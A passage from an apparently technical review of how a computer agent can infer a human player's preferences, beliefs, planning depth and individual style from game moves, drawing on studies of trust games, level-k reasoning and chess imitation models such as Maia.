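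Even standard models can give quite different answers. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared a method based on correlated equilibrium with one in which players make logit responses to each other's latest moves. When the simulated drivers' choices came from a correlated equilibrium, the correlated-equilibrium method had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the logit method. When the drivers acted without any coordination, the correlated-equilibrium method no longer matched their behaviour well, while the logit method predicted 73 percent of their actions. An agent that doesn't know how a person's choices depend on other players' moves would do well to fit both models and compare their predictions on rounds it didn't use for fitting.

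## Separating what a player wants from how the player reasons

A computer agent that relies on an equilibrium method can mistake a player's wrong expectations for preferences. It can also mistake limited foresight for a preference when a player looks less far ahead than the agent assumes.

### Three explanations for one move

In the sharing game, let *p* be the probability that the human assigns to receiving the bonus. Let γ be the weight that the human gives to points that arrive after the round, from 0 (ignores them) to 1 (counts them in full). In rounds 1 to 3, Share is then worth 4 + 5*w* + 4γ*p* and Keep is worth 6 + *w*, so Share is better by

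4*w* + 4γ*p* − 2.

The human's preference (*w*), belief (*p*) and foresight (γ) all affect this one number, and only the sum *w* + γ*p* matters. Under the logit rule with β = 1, three quite different people would each share in 73 percent of ordinary rounds:

- a doubtful person, who is selfish and looks ahead but thinks the bonus is only 75 percent likely (*w* = 0, *p* = 0.75, γ = 1)
- an impatient person, who is selfish and trusts the bonus but counts later points at three quarters of their value (*w* = 0, *p* = 1, γ = 0.75)
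- a generous person, who ignores later points altogether (*w* = 0.75, *p* = 1, γ = 0).

Changes to the rules would tell them apart.

| Version of the round | Doubtful | Impatient | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| No bonus | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Bonus guaranteed, but still paid later | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Bonus paid at once, but not guaranteed | 73% | 88% | 99% |

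Without the bonus, only the preference matters. Guaranteeing the bonus changes the player's belief, and paying it immediately makes foresight unnecessary. An agent that can't change the rules has to wait for situations that happen to differ in these ways, as round 4 does.

### Inferring beliefs

The same problem arises in any game or task with several steps. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the computer scientists' methods with those that economists developed separately for the same purpose, and count the unknowns. With *S* situations and *A* moves, a policy contains *S*(*A* − 1) independent probabilities. Explaining that policy requires the rewards, the player's beliefs about which situation will follow each move, and the weight on the future, which together make 1 + *S*(*A* − 1) + *S*²*A* numbers. With four situations and two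 moves, the observer would have to work out 37 numbers from 4.

Economists usually reduce the unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the player's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. In the sharing game, this assumption sets *p* to 1. If the agent also assumes that the human counts later points in full, the doubtful person's moves imply *w* = −0.25, and the agent would mistake the person's distrust of the bonus for mild spite.

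An observer can also fix the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. Given that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of each serve is evidence of the server's beliefs about the chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This suits tournament tennis, where few people doubt that the players want to win.

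Rawat and Rust add that little work has yet examined whether people choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they believe something false. To help a player, an agent has to distinguish these causes, because information corrects a false belief but does little for someone who can't work out what follows from it.

### Steps of reasoning about others

In most games, the player is uncertain about other people. In what economists call the *level-k* model, players reason about one another at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. In its standard example, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. In the Nash equilibrium,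 everyone picks 0.

A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is rather implausible. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, players instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed this version in 2004 and found that people take about 1.5 steps on average. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The expected average is then 40, so the player picks 27. A level-3 player picks 24, and even a player with unlimited depth goes no lower than about 22. A pick of 22 therefore suggests two steps of reasoning in the level-k model but very deep reasoning in the cognitive hierarchy.

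*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) states that one can infer a player's depth of reasoning from a game only if every depth up to the greatest one of interest leads to a different move. A negotiation game that other researchers had used for this purpose fails this condition. Suppose two players divide ten items. Each claims some, and they receive what they claimed only if the claims total ten or less. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3. A level-2 player expects a claim of 3 and so claims 7, like the level-0 player. The same thing happens whatever the level-0 player claims and however the players value the items, as long as every item is worth something to them.

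In any game with a limited number of available moves, the sequence of moves chosen at successive depths of reasoning must eventually repeat, so there is a greatest depth that moves can reveal. Zhang and Sarkar designed a game for five players in a ring that can reveal depths up to 9. Each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the neighbour on the left and 3 for being exactly 7 above the neighbour on the right. If level-0 players pick 20, the picks from depth 0 to depth 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and the pick at depth 10 is 20 again. Because the numbers go up as well as down, a player can't imitate deeper reasoning by subtracting the same amount each time.

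Zhang and Sarkar used this game and three others to test four language models. The models mostly reasoned to the right depth when given a description of how deeply their opponent reasoned. When they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included random errors, their accuracy fell sharply in some games. Their mistakes came from reasoning through the wrong number of steps, not from responding badly to the move they expected.

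The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes the player's utility function is known. If the player might also be generous, each combination of generosity and reasoning depth has to produce different play.

### Guilt, foresight and depth in the trust game

Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, estimated preferences and reasoning together in a ten-round game of trust. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A player's utility in each round is

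own payoff − α · max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0),

where the *guilt* parameter α measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Suppose the investor sends everything, so that the trustee holds 60. Keeping it all is worth 60 − 60α to the trustee, and an even split is worth 30. In a single round, the trustee therefore prefers to keep everything if α is below 0.5.

With α = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 36 to the trustee, only slightly more than the 30 from an even split. The trustee may well return half in the early rounds to attract larger investments later, just as the selfish planner in the sharing game shares for the bonus. To separate guilt from planning, the model gives each player three parameters.

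| Parameter | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (α) | 0, 0.4 or 1 | Dislike of being ahead of the partner |
| Planning horizon | 0, 2 or 7 rounds | How many later rounds the player considers |
| Depth of reasoning | 0 or 2 for investors, 0 or 1 for trustees | How far the player models the partner's thoughts |

Depth 0 involves more reasoning here than in the guessing game, because an investor at depth 0 already tries to learn how much guilt the trustee feels. A trustee at depth 1 also considers what the investor is learning, and can exploit it. In simulations, far-sighted trustees at depth 1 with α = 0.4 first returned more than half, which convinced naive investors that they were fair, and later kept most of the money. Trustees with a horizon of two rounds began to exploit their partners too early and earned less trust.

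The table leaves out some depths because they would produce identical play. A trustee at depth 0 believes that their actions won't affect the investor, so they gain nothing from modelling the investor and act like a trustee who doesn't. An investor who takes this into account gains no advantage over one who doesn't. An earlier study did not account for this and misclassified almost all low-guilt trustees at depth 1 as depth 2.

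To fit the model, Hula and colleagues simulated possible continuations of the game for every combination of parameters and chose the combination that made the observed moves most probable. They first tested this method on 2,025 simulated games whose true parameters they knew. Ten rounds were enough to recover guilt very reliably, but the method slightly overestimated the trustees' depth. Its worst error was to misclassify far-sighted investors as short-sighted when they played against impulsive trustees, because planning ahead brings no advantage against such a partner.

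The researchers then applied the model to 195 pairs of people. It gave the moves people actually made an average probability of about 31 percent, against 20 percent for guessing among the five categories of move. This is an improvement, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Trustees with borderline personality disorder had lower estimated guilt than healthy ones, and the investors who faced them had shorter estimated horizons. Hula and colleagues suggest that an erratic partner disrupts the investor's planning. Their own simulations suggest that the investors may instead have planned as far ahead as usual but had no opportunity to show it.

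Later work has used their horizon parameter to measure differences between people. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) used a model of this kind and found longer horizons among adults who had received intensive support as young children.

### How far ahead a player looks

In a competitive board game, the observer can take the goal for granted and concentrate on how the player plans. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a version of four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) puts the number of possible unfinished positions at about 12 million billion, too many for anyone to examine.

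Van Opheusden and colleagues' model has two main parts. A scoring function estimates how good a position looks, and a search explores the most promising continuations one position at a time. After each step, the search stops with a probability that the researchers estimate from people's moves, and a lower probability means deeper planning. For people with hours of practice, the search averaged 636 steps, which *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) equates to looking about five moves ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that players planned further ahead as they became more expert.

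Even an observer who knows a player's goal has to separate how the player judges positions from how far the player looks ahead. A player who ignores a threat may not have looked far enough to see it, or may have seen it and underestimated it. The same player's moves in other positions can help distinguish these explanations. Someone who underestimates threats will do so even when the threat is one move away, while someone who doesn't look far enough will miss only distant threats.

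However, a person's planning depth varies. The 2026 article argues that people new to a game think it through much less deeply than experts do. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants solved problems that required planning one to eight steps ahead. At every level of difficulty, the model with the minimum depth the problem required was most often the best explanation of their first attempts. A computer agent that has seen a person solve only easy problems therefore has little evidence of how far ahead that person can plan.

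*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) proposes a more general method, which attributes mistakes to a limited *inference budget*, the amount of computation a player does before moving. Suppose someone in a maze walks to their favourite exit when the route is simple, but settles for a worse exit when the route is confusing, even though the distances are the same. The logit rule can't account for this change because it makes the probability of a move depend only on how good the move is. A limited inference budget can explain it, since the person may run out of computation before finding the confusing route.

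The budget can change from one move to the next, so the model averages over every possible budget *b*:

P(move) = Σ_b P(*b*) · P(move | reward function, *b*).

Running a separate search for each budget would be slow, but many search methods need only one search to calculate the whole sum. They improve their answer step by step, so a search that looks 20 moves ahead has already found the answers for 1 to 19 moves.

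Jacob and colleagues first simulated five maze-walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. Their method recovered these numbers almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of new moves, compared with 20 percent for a logit model. This result shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about people because the simulated walkers followed the method's assumptions.

The advantage nearly disappeared with human data. One dataset covered 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The budget model and the logit model identified the right colour equally well, about 84 percent of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for an earlier model that varied how far players relied on their first impressions.

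The estimated budgets are more informative than these small differences. In chess, budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared not to reason about their partner at all. The researchers estimated a separate budget for each group, and the method does not force stronger groups to have larger ones. The chess result has one weakness, because Jacob and colleagues learned a single scoring function from six million moves by all kinds of players and only then estimated the budgets. If weaker players also judge positions differently, their estimated budgets will partly reflect that difference.

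### Depth and noise across 2,416 games

Many models use the same reasoning depth and amount of noise for every game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and never learned the results. In every game, each player chose between two moves. The 2,416 computer-generated games covered nearly every possible ranking of the payoffs.

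The researchers scored each model on a scale from 0 percent for random guessing to 100 percent for a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs. All the models in the table except the Nash equilibrium also allow for risk aversion.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1, same noise in every game | 82% |
| Level 2, with separate values for the player's noise and the noise they expect from the opponent, same in every game | 86% |
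| Level 2, only the player's own noise varies by game | 94% |
| Level 2, only the expected noise varies by game | 74% |
| Level 2, both kinds of noise vary by game | 96% |
| Both kinds of noise and the mixture of levels vary by game | 97% |

Keeping the noise fixed lowered the model's performance by about ten percentage points, while keeping the depth fixed at 2 lowered it by only one. These figures describe groups of about 39 people per game, so they don't contradict the evidence that individuals change their depth from game to game. They suggest that an agent should expect more errors in some games than in others. People's choices were noisier when it took more steps of reasoning to reach the equilibrium, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored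 higher on the researchers' complexity index.

One of the strongest predictors of noise was inequality between the players' highest possible payoffs. Zhu and colleagues count this inequality as a form of complexity, but their model assumes that people care only about their own payoff. If some participants gave up points to avoid an unfair result, the model would have had to treat those choices as noise, and so may have classified part of what people wanted as a failure to reason.

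### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person's foresight may also change within a single game. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. In its adversarial method, one network learns to tell a simulated player's actions from a real person's. This network provides a reward function, which the simulated player learns to maximise.

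Kim and colleagues trained four simulated players for each task. All four had the same reward function but added up its rewards over different time horizons, such as 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Another network estimated the probability of each horizon in each situation. Because the reward function was fixed, the model could explain differences between situations only by a change in horizon. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's, in road layouts or traffic that the models had not been trained on.

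| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of horizons, constant within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of horizons that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The two mixture models have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them comes from letting foresight vary with the situation, not just from greater flexibility. Limiting foresight at all made a larger difference in the pedestrian task. Direct imitation still predicted best, though it does not estimate what people wanted.

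The inferred horizons are harder to trust than the predictions. Near other vehicles, the model shifted towards shorter horizons for pedestrians and longer ones for drivers. The measure of this shift for individual drivers was only weakly reproducible when the researchers repeated the training, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.28. The model may also label some other habit as short foresight because it leads to similar actions. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this by changing people's foresight directly, for example by putting them under time pressure.

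### What additional parameters cost

Separate parameters for beliefs, foresight and noise can stop an observer from mistaking one for another, but they also make it easier to fit any behaviour at all. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for every move equals the logarithm of its observed probability. Under the logit rule with β = 1, this reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, however far ahead the observer assumes the player looks. The reward function already includes the effects of the player's reasoning, so behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

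The trick fails when the rules change. A selfish, forward-looking human shares in 88 percent of the rounds with a bonus, so the artificial rewards are log 0.88 = −0.13 for Share and log 0.12 = −2.12 for Keep. If the agent removes the bonus, these rewards still predict sharing in 88 percent of rounds, but the human will share in only 12 percent.

Extra flexibility can even make predictions worse. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the model in which only the expected noise varied by game scored 74 percent, compared with 86 percent for the simpler model with fixed values. The flexible model includes the simpler one as a special case, so it could have done at least as well, but training didn't find the right values. The more successful flexible models also did well on a harder test, predicting choices in new games. After training on the first experiment, the level-2 model with both kinds of varying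 noise explained 89 percent of the variation in choices across the 500 new games, compared with 81 percent for the version with fixed noise.

Some of the variation in people's moves is random, so no model can predict them perfectly. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) uses neural networks to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves in four-in-a-row. A planning model that predicts much less accurately than this has missed a pattern in people's play.

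An observer can check whether a model could fit any behavior by looking for results it rules out. Suppose the computer agent assumes β = 1 and sees many rounds of each version of the sharing game. The human shares in 12 percent of rounds without the bonus, 73 percent when the bonus is guaranteed, and 77 percent when it arrives at once. These figures imply *w* = 0, γ = 0.75 and *p* = 0.8, so the model predicts that the human will share in 60 percent of ordinary rounds. If the true figure is 70 percent, the model is wrong.

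But if the agent also estimates β, it can match all four percentages exactly, with β = 0.84, γ = 0.89, *p* = 0.95 and *w* = −0.09. The negative *w* makes the human look slightly spiteful, and the fit no longer shows any sign of a problem. A fifth version of the round, in which Share gives the computer only 1 point, would make the model testable again. In that version *w* would not affect the choice, and the model's prediction is that the human would share in 76 percent of rounds.

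## Predicting an individual player's moves without inferring preferences

A computer agent that only has to predict a person's next move can copy the person's policy directly, without modeling rewards, beliefs or foresight. Computer scientists call this *imitation*. The agent trains a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, on positions from past games and the moves people made in them. The trained network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. Researchers have done much of this work in chess because the website Lichess publishes billions of games by players of all levels.

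Training makes the recorded moves as probable as possible. For *N* recorded moves, it minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where aᵢ is the move someone made in position sᵢ. A move with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The formula doesn't mention winning. If most people lose their queen in some position, the best network is the one that predicts they will lose it.

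### From average players to individuals

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks, each trained on games by Lichess players with similar skill ratings. Each network was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on. *Move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the player made the network's most probable move, peaked at just over 52 percent. Engines built to find the best move were less accurate at every level for which Maia had a network.

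Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that receives a *vector*, a list of learned numbers, for the player's rating band. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues describe Maia-3 in *Chessformer* (May 2026). Maia-3 blends two vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a rating of 1500 gives 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. The network receives one blend for the player and one for the opponent. Maia-3 predicted the move correctly in 57.1 percent of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for Maia. It also receives the previous seven positions, which improved its predictions substantially. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses.

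These networks predict the moves of a typical player of a given strength. To imitate one person's play, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues continued Maia's training on that person's games alone in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020).

| Games by the player | Accuracy of the closest Maia | Accuracy of the personal copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
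| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the copy was worse than the general model, probably because it overfit to those games. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which take about 1,000 hours.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 games. Their system, Maia4All, works in four steps:

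1. Train Maia-2 further on *prototypes*, players from every rating band with long records, and give each prototype a vector of their own.
2. Use a second network to find the prototypes whose play most resembles the new player's games.
3. Start the new player's vector at a weighted average of those prototypes' vectors.
4. Adjust this vector to fit the new player's moves, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

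On 110 new players, accuracy rose from 51.4 percent for Maia-2 to 53.2 percent. The earlier method needed 5,000 games for a gain of the same size. Most of the improvement came from what the system had learned from other players. Without the prototypes, 20 games added less than half a percentage point. Increasing the number of games from 20 to 500 while using the prototypes added only about 0.4 points more. Twenty games seem to be enough to identify which prototypes a player resembles, but the system had up to 2,500 games from each prototype to learn from.

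Maia-3's 57.1 percent and Maia4All's 53.2 percent come from different test sets, but Maia-2 scored about the same on both, which suggests that the sets are similarly difficult. If so, a better general model improved predictions by about five percentage points, and information about the individual improved them by about two. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that information about the individual helped even less for players rated above 3000. In fast games, adding an engine's analysis to Maia-3 raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent, and adding a vector for each player's style raised it by another 0.2 points. Knowing the position and the player's skill apparently helps much more than knowing who the player is.

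### Stable habits and variable moves

A small advantage in predicting a player's moves is enough to identify that player, because it accumulates over many moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took unlabelled games by one of 400 players, ran all 400 personal copies on them, and chose the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would identify the right player 0.25 percent of the time.

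| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Suppose the right copy predicts 55 percent of moves and a wrong one 50 percent. Over 100 games with 40 moves each, they get about 2,200 and 2,000 right. If the moves are independent, each total has a standard deviation of about 32, so the right copy should easily score highest. Over ten games, the totals are about 220 and 200 with a standard deviation of about 10, and some of the 399 wrong copies may well score higher than the right one.

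Opening moves make identification easier because many players memorise a few openings and repeat them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, call this somewhat unsatisfying evidence, since the player isn't making new decisions. They therefore also tested their method without the first 15 moves by each side, after which almost every position is new. It still identified 55 percent of the players from 100 games each, down from 98 percent, partly because there were fewer moves to compare. A method that looked only at how much each move weakened the player's position identified at most 1.4 percent. Players of similar strength therefore differ recognisably in the moves they choose, even when those moves are about equally good.

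Tang and colleagues point out that a player won't always make the same choice in the same position, which keeps the best possible move-prediction accuracy far below 100 percent. Yet their system could pick the right player from 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time after about 20 games. These findings are compatible because a policy consists of probabilities, which can stay stable while the moves vary. For example, a player might choose one move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, year after year.

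Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, formalize this idea by defining a player's style as a fixed probability distribution over whole games, with each game an independent draw. Under some technical conditions, enough games distinguish any two styles, and the error in the estimated style shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for *N* games. Their description of a game records the order of events, so it can distinguish a player who is accurate in simple positions from one who is accurate in difficult ones, even if their average accuracy is the same. They tested the approach on simulated players, whose styles were fixed. Real players' styles change, which is partly why Tang and colleagues used only one year of each prototype's games.

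Some habits also carry over to new opponents. Hanna (*Amadeus*, 2026) trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without any of the games they had played against one another. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared their games with 1,609 real games between the eight players. In one version, the difference between simulated and real openings fell from 0.55 with a generic elite model to 0.44, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The correct matching of models to players gave the closest openings of all 40,320 possible matchings. Part of the improvement may come from the small number of real games per pair, and the proportions of wins, draws and losses became no more realistic. A player's favourite openings apparently carry over to new opponents more easily than results, which depend on the whole game.

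### What move accuracy leaves out

Move-matching accuracy is a poor measure for a player whose choices vary. If a player chooses one move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, a model that assigns exactly these probabilities and predicts the more likely move is right 60 percent of the time. A model that gives the first move a probability of 100 percent has the same accuracy. If the first model instead picks its moves at random according to its probabilities, it matches the player only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, so it scores lower than the second model even though its probabilities are correct.

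Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, criticise the measure for this reason and because it ignores how someone plays over the long run. They built models of 16 twentieth-century champions. They reduced every move, with the positions before and after it, to a point on a map, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the model's and the champion's moves fell in each cell. On their measure, which is 0 for identical patterns, two sets of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, while games by different champions differed by at least 0.101.

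Adding a search through possible continuations lowered the models' average accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 percent but brought their style closer to the champions', reducing the difference from 0.141 to 0.101. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can play in a champion's style without choosing the same moves, though they warn that the search and the compression may simply have smoothed out the differences.

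That warning seems important because a model can match how often a player makes each move and still be wrong about when. In the sharing game, a model that shares in a random 75 percent of rounds has the same sharing rate as a player who shares three times and then keeps, but it would be no use for predicting round 4.

An agent that needs good predictions can judge its model by the average probability the model gave to the moves the player made, which is also what training improves. This measure rewards correct probabilities but still scores each position separately. Using 20 games, Maia4All raised this average (a geometric mean) from about 22 to 23 percent.

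### Copies compared with models of preferences

Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*. They recorded 38 people playing ten levels of MiniDungeons, a small maze game with monsters, potions and treasure. They then trained programs called *clones*, each to repeat one player's actions, and programs called *personas*, each to maximise a utility function that the researchers wrote themselves. The "treasure collector" persona, for example, gained 1 for treasure and 0.5 for reaching the exit, and lost 0.01 for every step. The other four personas were designed, respectively, to kill monsters, avoid death, hurry, and simply reach the exit.

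The researchers tested clones and personas on levels not used for training. They checked how often each program took the same next step as the player and how often it went for the same next target, such as a particular kind of item. They also fitted a third type of program to a single recording and tested it on the same one, to see how closely such a program could match a person at all.

| Program | Same next step | Same next target |
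|---|---|---|
| Persona | 75% | 62% |
| Clone | 77% | 66% |
| Program fitted to the recording it was tested on | 81% | 61% |

The clones were only slightly better than the personas, even though the personas' utility functions didn't come from any player's moves. The third program matched the most steps but the fewest targets, so matching more of a player's steps does not guarantee a closer match to their plans.

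The result is limited evidence about individual preferences, because the treasure collector gave the best match on next steps in 326 of the 380 recordings, although treasure only increased a counter. One sensible guess about what people wanted was therefore nearly enough for the whole group. A designer may find it harder to guess preferences in a game where people want different things. Holmgård and colleagues propose starting with personas and adjusting their utilities wherever a player departs from them.

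Spronck and den Teuling (2010), in *Player Modeling in Civilization IV*, tried to recover preferences in a much more complicated game, in which players build rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. The game's computer players have preferences written into their code, such as a value of 5 for culture or 2 for religion, so the researchers could train a program on about 55,000 observations labelled with the players' true preferences. This is impossible with people. The program learned to estimate seven preferences from information such as the number of cities and the size of the army.

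The program worked on new games played by the six leaders it had been trained on. For six other leaders, it did worse on every preference than always guessing the most common value. It had mostly learned to recognise styles of play, and it labelled the new leader Washington as Mansa Musa, another peaceful leader with a strong economy.

The results for two human players were mixed. For an experienced player, the program was right about the interest in culture 92 percent of the time and the interest in gold 81 percent, compared with 51 and 56 percent for guessing the most common value. For a casual player, it never beat that guess. The researchers had to assign both people's preferences from their written comments. They had also asked the experienced player to keep to one goal throughout each game, and the program's success depended on that consistency.

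### When the rules or the stakes change

With enough data and familiar conditions, direct imitation usually predicts a player's next move at least as well as a preference model does. It also beat every model with a reward function in Kim and colleagues' road-crossing and driving tasks. But imitation requires a lot of data, though most of it can come from other people. A preference model can work with much less if someone already knows roughly what players care about, as with the personas or the trading model that Gal and colleagues fitted to 192 rounds.

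The advantage of copying can disappear when conditions change. The tests of Maia4All and Maia-3 covered only fast games and excluded positions where a player was short of time. According to Carlson, Maia-3 predicts less well in somewhat slower games, even though the rules are the same and the players' goals presumably are too.

A change in the stakes can be worse. Suppose a player usually values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, and must choose between two moves.

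| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value in an ordinary game | Value when a draw is as good as a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Quiet | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A player who usually chooses sharp moves may need only a draw in the last round to win a tournament. A preference model can raise the value of a draw to 1, the same as a win, and predict a quiet move. A model trained to imitate the player's past games will still favour a sharp move, unless its training data include enough games where a draw was sufficient and label them as such.

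The preference model works well only if its utilities are accurate, however. In Villin and colleagues' simulations, a reward function inferred from a single world did worse in new worlds than a copy of the observed behavior. An agent with a good copy and a doubtful preference model might use the copy in familiar situations and the preference model only when something important has changed.

### Which moves the player would call mistakes

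A copy gives each move a probability, and a habitual blunder can be more probable than a brilliant move. To call a move a mistake, the agent needs a standard that the copy doesn't contain. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used the Stockfish chess engine and estimates of the chance of winning, and counted a move as a blunder if it reduced that chance by more than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable for rated games, where most people want to win. But when the father deliberately leaves a piece for his daughter at draughts, the same standard would count his move as a blunder, and a copy of his play would predict the move without showing that it was deliberate.

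The agent can't get around this by treating a player's unusual moves as the mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave their personal copies only the blunders from 100 games, about a third of all moves, the copies identified 98.9 percent of players, compared with 98.3 percent from all moves. The difference is two or three players in 400, which is weak evidence that blunders are more personal than good moves. The high accuracy from blunders alone is much better evidence that blunders are personal at all. If they were independent slips that anyone of the same strength might make, they would reveal little about who made them. Many of a player's mistakes must be habits, which a copy predicts as confidently as the player's other habits.

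A model that copies a player's moves also doesn't show what the player knew. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low skill setting and the best move at a high one. Using simple classifiers, they could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal numbers with about 96 percent accuracy at every skill setting. When they retrained only the network's last layer, the share of best moves at the lowest setting rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

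The network can therefore reproduce a beginner's blunder while still containing information about the threat that makes it a blunder. The beginner may have overlooked the threat, or may have seen it and gambled that the opponent wouldn't. A beginner who overlooked it would certainly call the move a mistake, but one who gambled might not. The network predicts the same move in both cases.

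## Players who are still learning or who adapt to the computer

A beginner who overlooks a threat in the first game may spot a similar one in the tenth. The beginner wants to win in every game but chooses worse moves in the early ones. A computer agent that gives early and late moves equal weight can therefore misjudge what the player wants.

### Early moves that misstate a preference

A selfish player in the sharing game might overlook the bonus in the first 20 rounds that carry one. Under the logit rule with β = 1, this player shares in bonus rounds with probability 0.119 before noticing the bonus and 0.881 afterward. The computer agent might assume that the player knew about the bonus all along and followed one policy throughout. Under that assumption, Share is worth 2 + 4*w* more than Keep in these rounds, so the agent can calculate *w* from the overall frequency of sharing in them.

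| Rounds after noticing the bonus | Expected frequency of sharing, all rounds | Inferred *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 60 | 69% | −0.30 |
| 180 | 80% | −0.15 |
| 980 | 87% | −0.03 |

The true value is 0, but after 40 rounds the agent mistakes an indifferent player for a spiteful one, and it has not fully corrected this error after 200 rounds.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to test the effect of wrongly assuming that a learning player follows a fixed policy. The players moved around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewarding squares. Each rewarding square had one of five values from 0 to 4, which gave 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave each function a probability of 4 percent. After 181 attempts by the player, an observer who assumed a fixed policy still gave the true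 function a probability barely above 4 percent. The earliest attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers record them.

Mistakes about the details of how a player learns did much less harm. One parameter, from 0 to 1, set how much a player relied on the results of a whole attempt rather than on estimates of what would follow each move. When its true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent. An agent that roughly accounts for learning may therefore do much better than one that ignores it, though Giles and Chan tested no human players.

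### What a predictor can learn from a learner

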